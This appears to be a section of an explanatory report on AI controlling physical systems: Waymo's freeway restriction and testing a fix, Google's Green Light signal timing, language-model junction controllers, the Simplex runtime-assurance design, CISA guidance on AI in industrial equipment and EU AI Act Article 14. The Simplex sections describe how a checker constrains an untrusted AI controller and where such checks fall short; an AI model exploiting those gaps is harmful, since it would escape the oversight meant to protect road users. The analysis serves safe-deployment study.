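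- When local officials declare an emergency zone, a company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and no others may enter.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, and a car stuck in traffic may need much longer to leave the zone. The zones are meant for emergencies, so they would not have kept cars away from planned roadworks.

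The reporting rules also changed, and companies no longer have to report every time a test driver switches off the automated system. They report crashes, miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to retrieve or drive it. Most of the long stops during the blackout would not count as immobilizations, because the car eventually drove on by itself. An uneventful drive through a closed construction zone doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories either, unless an officer sees it and writes a notice.

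A company must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety operator and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy ordinary cars commercially. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about one in 33,000 miles. This testing can reveal a system that is plainly unready, but not one that fails at one closure in 200. The rules also require a structured safety case, in which the company argues from evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

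### What would show that a fix works

The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV has not published a numerical standard or a timetable.

A period without incidents is one of the least reliable signs that a fix has worked, though it is the most obvious. Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and the incidents in the November recall begin in October. If there were none in between, Waymo had more than three months of apparent success before its cars entered closures 11 times in six weeks. Waymo may have changed its software again, or its cars may have met different closures. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how many closures the cars passed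 correctly.

The closure is the better unit. Suppose the old software entered one closure in 200. It would then pass 100 closures in a row without entering one 61% of the time, so a clean run of 100 would be almost no evidence that a fix had worked. It would take about 600 clean closures to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence, and about 6,000 to show a tenfold improvement. These need to be different closures, because sixty cars that pass the same row of cones on one evening should count as little more than one test.

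Waymo can start by running the new software on its recordings of the 24 entries. The software has to pass this test, but passing proves little, because engineers can tune software to 24 known cases, much as Wu and colleagues' guides were tuned to the tasks they were tested on. A stronger test would use closures that somebody else chose and the engineers have never seen, with missing signs, fallen cones, rain, darkness and workers who behave unpredictably. It could run partly in simulation and partly on a closed track.

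Testing on real roads is still necessary because a simulator contains only what its designers thought of. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel. They can stop the car from entering a closed section, but each time they do, it must count as a software failure. They also have to stay attentive through many hours without a closure, which the safety operator in Tempe failed to do.

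The tests should also look for mistakes that the fix introduces. Waymo traced part of the fault to software that prioritized the wrong one of two hazards. Giving construction zones higher priority could make a car brake hard for a few cones stored on the shoulder, and on a freeway the vehicle behind might not stop in time. Waymo would therefore need to show both how often the new software misses real closures and how often it slows down for closures that don't exist.

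A Waymo car can't rely on maps or published schedules for traffic breaks, because police create them on the spot, so it has to infer what the officer wants. The Highway Patrol could test the software by staging traffic breaks on a closed road with different numbers of cars and lanes. If the software can't recognise them reliably, it could follow a simpler rule of never overtaking a police car with its lights on that is moving in the same direction. This would sometimes delay passengers behind an officer who was only driving to the next exit, but the mistake would be harmless in most traffic.

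The April rules would allow the DMV to reopen freeways in stages. It could start with a few cars, on a few routes, at hours with few planned closures, and expand only after Waymo's cars had handled a set number of closures correctly. If one car entered a closed lane, the DMV could return the whole fleet to city streets until Waymo had explained the error. In May, seven cars entered closed lanes in one day, and Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. A rule that automatically removed Waymo's other cars from that freeway after the first entry might have prevented some of the other six, depending on how close together the entries were.

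## AI control of traffic signals and industrial equipment

A badly timed traffic signal can affect more people than a driverless car's mistake, because it affects everyone who uses the junction, not just those near one car. Google's AI helps to time signals in real cities, where engineers can reject its proposals. In simulators, researchers have also let language models choose for themselves which traffic gets a green light.

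### Timings that engineers approve

Google's program, Green Light, works from anonymised data on how phones move through a city. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, formerly Boston's Chief of Streets, explains the process in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*:

1. The software works out from the movement of traffic when each signal turns green and in what order.
2. It looks for small changes that would reduce delay, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. (A phase is a set of movements that have a green light together.)
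3. A city engineer sees the proposal on a dashboard and accepts or rejects it. Google Research's *Green Light* claims that engineers can make an accepted change in as little as five minutes with the city's existing tools.
4. Within a few weeks, Google measures the effect and recommends keeping the change or reversing it.

Google's software is not connected to Boston's signal controllers, so the signal timings stay the same until an engineer changes them. Traffic continues on the old timings while the engineer considers a change, whereas permission prompts in software hold up the agent's work.

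Google's Green Light AI program covered 70 intersections in 12 cities when it was announced in 2023, according to Popular Science, and 14 cities in 2024, according to the City of Boston. Vancouver's free pilot began on 17 July 2026 and will run until the end of 2027 (Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*). Boston has made changes at more than a quarter of its 900 signals since 2024.

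Franklin-Hodge reports that delay fell by 13% on average at the modified intersections, and by 27% at several busy ones in the Back Bay neighbourhood. But the city reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because they had not helped or had made things worse. Google has been more optimistic. According to Blaze News, a Google vice president said in 2023 that early numbers showed "potential" for 30% fewer stops.

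Boston's figures are also not fully independent, because Google's software supplies the measurements. Franklin-Hodge acknowledges that the city lacks a good system for measuring such changes quickly. He does not say whether the 13% includes the reversed changes. If it covers only the two-thirds that the city kept, the average over all attempts is closer to 9%. Some of the problems turned out to be broken detectors or wrongly configured plans, so repairs may account for part of the gain. A city could resolve much of this uncertainty by making the proposed changes at a random half of the intersections and comparing the two halves.

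Engineers have good reasons to review the proposals. The software sometimes gets the order of the phases wrong at complex intersections, and it doesn't account for pedestrians. A longer signal cycle near a train station might help drivers but delay a larger number of pedestrians. Boston also requires at least 20 seconds of crossing time on a 45-foot crosswalk, however few people use it.

Manchester's engineers often ignored Project Green Light's recommendations, partly because these didn't account for bus routes, according to Futurism's summary of Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*. Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI* quotes a Manchester transport official who praises the program for directing engineers to signals that might need attention. The two accounts are compatible, because an engineer can value that help without accepting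 the proposed timings.

Engineers had approved every change that Boston later reversed. Measurements taken afterwards caught the failures that their review had missed. Relying on later measurement works for signal timings because the city can restore the old plan, and the only harm is a few weeks of delays for drivers.

### A language model at a simulated junction

*EvolveSignal* (2025) points out that many cities still run fixed timing plans, which are cheap, stable and easy to understand. Adaptive controllers respond to current traffic. One, MaxPressure, uses a short formula that gives the green light to the movements whose queues before the junction most exceed the queues beyond it. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator.

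Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessLight*, put a language model in charge of each junction in a simulated city. The model receives queue lengths, vehicle counts and recent trends for its own junction and the neighbouring ones. It is instructed to work through a fixed series of checks, including local demand, congestion beyond the junction, coordination with neighbours and fairness to each direction. For example, if the longest queue is heading east but the road beyond the junction is full, a green light would let few of those vehicles through. The model then chooses one of four signal phases. Each green lasts 15 seconds, followed by three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red in every direction.

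The model is small, with 3 billion parameters. To find the best signal phase for each training situation, the researchers simulated every possible phase and compared the resulting traffic. A larger model wrote out reasoning that led to the best phase. The researchers trained the small model on 500 of these examples, then trained it on 3,000 more by rewarding its final choice and each step of its reasoning.

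Every reasoning step had to include claims that software could check, such as that one queue was longer than another. A step with a false claim scored −1. Any other step scored the share of the larger model's key claims that it contained. Zhao and colleagues scored the steps because a model that misjudges a queue can still choose the right phase by luck, and a reward for the result alone would reinforce the misjudgment. On one traffic flow from each of two cities, average travel times were 306 and 334 seconds after training with rewards for the result alone, and 289 and 315 seconds with the full method.

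The researchers trained all the learned controllers on an invented city. They then tested the controllers, without further training, for a simulated hour on each of five traffic flows from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 410 | 522 | 463 | 565 | 554 |
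| MaxPressure | 305 | 318 | 298 | 344 | 439 |
| Best reinforcement learning controller | 299 | 293 | 286 | 329 | 408 |
| Same language model before training | 328 | 356 | 327 | 354 | 438 |
| ProcessLight | 289 | 293 | 284 | 315 | 407 |

ProcessLight cut travel times by 26% to 44% compared with fixed timing, but MaxPressure, a formula that needs no AI, achieved roughly 80% to 90% of that reduction.

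The comparison with reinforcement learning is less clear, because the published results seem to mix up two of the traffic flows. Average queue length divided by average waiting time should be close to the number of vehicles arriving per second. By this test, the reinforcement learning results for Jinan 1 belong with the other controllers' results for Jinan 2, and vice versa. When the flows are matched correctly, ProcessLight leads on all five, but only by 0.2% to 4.1%. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. A city could also train a reinforcement learning controller on its own traffic, which might close the gap.

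The language model does have the advantage of producing explanations an engineer can read. It also cannot cause a collision by turning conflicting lights green, because none of its four phases contains conflicting movements and the simulator adds the yellow and red intervals.

### Slow answers, failed detectors and accidents

Real traffic keeps moving while a language model writes out its reasoning, whereas a simulator can be paused. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, argue that changing phases requires a response in less than a second, which is difficult to get from a language model. A controller that chooses once every 20 seconds has more time, but still less than the 23 seconds GPT-5 took per call in the in-car assistant tests.

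A delay between a signal controller's decision and its effect can make traffic much worse. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement learning controllers in one simulator and moved them to an altered one that stood in for a real street. Every kind of change made traffic worse, and delays of 20 to 60 seconds had the largest effect. Of the sensor problems, complete failure of some detectors typically did the least harm, and detectors that covered only a short stretch of road did the most.

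Al Rafi and colleagues also tested 18 remedies. Some worked consistently against delays and restrictions on phase changes. Remedies for the other problems could help in one road network but make things worse in another. The best remedies generally estimated the missing information, such as the true number of vehicles when a reading was faulty.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, tried this kind of reconstruction on real measurements. They took an hour of readings from 12 detector channels at a working intersection, removed half the channels and had a model estimate the missing values from the rest. In separate traffic simulations, their method reduced average travel time by about 13% when sensors failed. The method relies on another program to detect the failure first.

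The same team connected roadside radars, computers and a commercial signal controller for just over nine hours. The system had a decision ready in 99.79% of the one-second cycles and never called for a phase outside the signal plan. This test was closer to real operation than any of the simulations, but it provides evidence only about the system's speed and dependability, not its effect on traffic. The controller was not a language model, and the researchers timed the reconstruction model separately.

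Language models may be better suited to handling accidents and roadworks, because much of the information arrives as text. In Wei and colleagues' design, the model reads the time, place and type of an incident, consults similar reports and adjusts the settings of a conventional controller. If a crash blocks a lane, the model can lower the lane's assumed capacity, and the controller calculates the green times. The model never switches the lights itself, though a wrong estimate can still cause a queue. *SIGMA* (2026) uses a language model to pass on priorities for emergency vehicles to its controller, which can keep working without that input.

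Wei and colleagues tested their design in four simulated cases, and Zhao and colleagues also worked only in simulation, so neither study can show how a language model would perform on real traffic signals. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, a review by Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), lists the gap between simulation and reality among the main obstacles to deployment, along with latency and invented facts.

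### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

A city could use an AI controller without relying on it for safety. In runtime assurance, a complex controller may act only as long as a simple, verified one could still keep the system safe afterwards. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It works in four steps:

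1. The complex controller, for instance a language model, proposes an action.
2. A checker predicts the state that would follow.
3. If the simple controller could keep the system safe from that state onwards, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over.

The third step requires more than a safe next state. Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can stay inside S indefinitely. If the system is in state x and the proposed action u leads to state f(x, u), the checker allows u only if

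f(x, u) ∈ R.

A system that starts in R never leaves it, because every permitted action leads to another state in R and the simple controller can, by definition, keep the system there. This holds however bad the language model's proposals are, provided that the checker's prediction and the simple controller are correct.

Suppose a junction has only two directions, east–west and north–south, and four rules:

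- The two directions never have green or yellow at the same time.
- Each green lasts at least seven seconds.
- Three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red in every direction separate one green from the next.
- Neither direction waits more than 90 seconds between greens.

The east–west signal has just turned green. Four seconds later, the AI requests a green for north–south, and the checker rejects the request because the minimum green time has not passed. The AI repeats the request at seven seconds, and the checker allows it. The east–west signal turns yellow for three seconds, then red, and north–south turns green two seconds later, at the twelve-second mark. The checker would reject a request for green in both directions at any time.

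The fourth rule requires the checker to look ahead. Suppose the AI keeps extending the east–west green, and north–south traffic has been waiting for 85 seconds. One more second would still be within the 90-second limit, but the change to north–south takes five seconds, so the total wait would reach at least 91. The state at 86 seconds is therefore safe but no longer recoverable. The checker refuses the extension at 85 seconds, and the simple controller starts the change.

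With four phases, the checker has to act earlier. If three phases are waiting, it must allow 29 seconds for the last one to turn green, which covers three five-second changes and two seven-second minimum greens.

Part of this design already exists in signal equipment. In Li and colleagues' set-up, a roadside computer checked each recommendation, and the commercial controller enforced the permitted phases and timings. Al Rafi and colleagues simulated the rules that American signals follow. Their simulation dropped any forbidden request and kept the current phase. This prevents conflicting greens, but an AI that kept making forbidden requests could leave one direction waiting indefinitely unless a maximum green time ended the phase. A fixed cycle is a better fallback because it serves every direction. The restrictions on phase changes were among the least harmful changes that Al Rafi and colleagues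 tested, so such rules may add little to travel time.

### A safe junction can still jam a city

Runtime assurance can enforce only conditions that engineers can write down and check in time. The four rules still allow many bad decisions. For example, the AI could follow all four while giving the quieter direction 80 seconds of green and the busier one only seven. With two changes of five seconds each, a full cycle would last 97 seconds, and the busier direction would wait exactly 90.

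If 1,800 vehicles an hour can pass through each lane under a continuous green, the busy road gets through about

1,800 × 7 / 97 = 130 vehicles an hour per lane.

If 900 vehicles arrive in an hour, the queue grows by 770. At seven metres per vehicle, it fills a 200-metre block in a little over two minutes and then blocks the junction behind it. An ambulance in that queue is dangerously delayed, even though the signals never gave conflicting traffic a green light at the same time.

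Engineers could add a rule against sending vehicles into a full road, but the checker would have to rely on detectors to enforce it. To verify a minimum green time, it needs only a clock and the state of the lights. If a detector wrongly reports that a full road is empty, the checker will let vehicles in, much as Cruise's software followed a sensible pull-over rule after misreading the collision.

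Rules for each junction can also miss problems that spread between junctions. Franklin-Hodge warns that a local improvement may move a queue to an intersection with less room for it, and that Green Light does not analyse a whole corridor or network. If a shared AI service failed during rush hour, a whole city could fall back to fixed timing at once, which would be safe at each junction but would slow traffic across the city. San Francisco's blackout was worse than this because the signals went dark and driverless cars had to decide when to cross.

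### Guidance for industrial equipment

Operators of factories, power stations and water systems face the same choice between AI that advises and AI that acts. The control equipment at these sites, like traffic signals, is operational technology, the term for programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world.

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart published joint guidance with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles:

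- Understand AI: know its particular risks, and train staff to check its output.
- Consider whether AI belongs in the system: compare it with established technology, and protect the plant's data.
- Establish governance: assign responsibilities, and test the AI away from live equipment first.
- Build in oversight and failsafes: monitor the AI, log its decisions, and plan for its failure.

The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They note that predictive models typically run close to the equipment to look for signs of faults, while language models typically run in business networks. They also prefer designs in which data leaves the plant's network but the AI has no permanent connection back into it, so it cannot operate a valve while disconnected.

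In the agencies' worked example, AI gives advice, as it does in Green Light. An invented company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. A system that changed the generator's settings could do physical damage, and the agencies warn that problems with such active systems can escalate before operators notice them.

The guidance states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." It asks operators to agree on each party's responsibilities, including those of the AI's vendors, and to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual operation. But it warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, in which case the manual fallback would not work. It recommends continuing to train staff to work without the AI and to check its output against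 other sensors or their own senses.

The agencies also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Human approval is practical for a new timing plan but not for individual signal changes. If an AI made a choice for each of Boston's 900 signals every 20 seconds, engineers would have to approve 2,700 choices a minute. People can set the rules and decide when to switch the AI off, but an automated checker would have to judge each choice.

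The guidance is voluntary expert advice on how to limit the risk. It contains no failure rates from working plants, so it cannot show how often AI control goes wrong in practice or how well staff manage the return to manual operation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems also cover AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III). Article 14 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify what the organisation using it must do.

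The Simplex design fits well with Article 14, which requires that a person be able to stop the system in a safe state. Switching off the AI at a junction would hand control to the fixed cycle, so the lights would keep working. The article does not require a person to approve every action.

Whether Article 14 applies depends largely on what counts as a "safety component". The Act's preamble describes these as components that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the system to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A checker that prevents conflicting green signals seems closer to that description than an AI meant only to shorten queues, so the AI's developer could argue that Article 14 does not apply to it. However, the Act also counts components whose failure endangers health, and a traffic jam can delay an ambulance. The case for excluding Google's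 Green Light is stronger because engineers decide on every change.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including road traffic and utilities, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, no enforcement record will show how regulators interpret "safety component" or what they accept as effective oversight of a signal that changes several times a minute.
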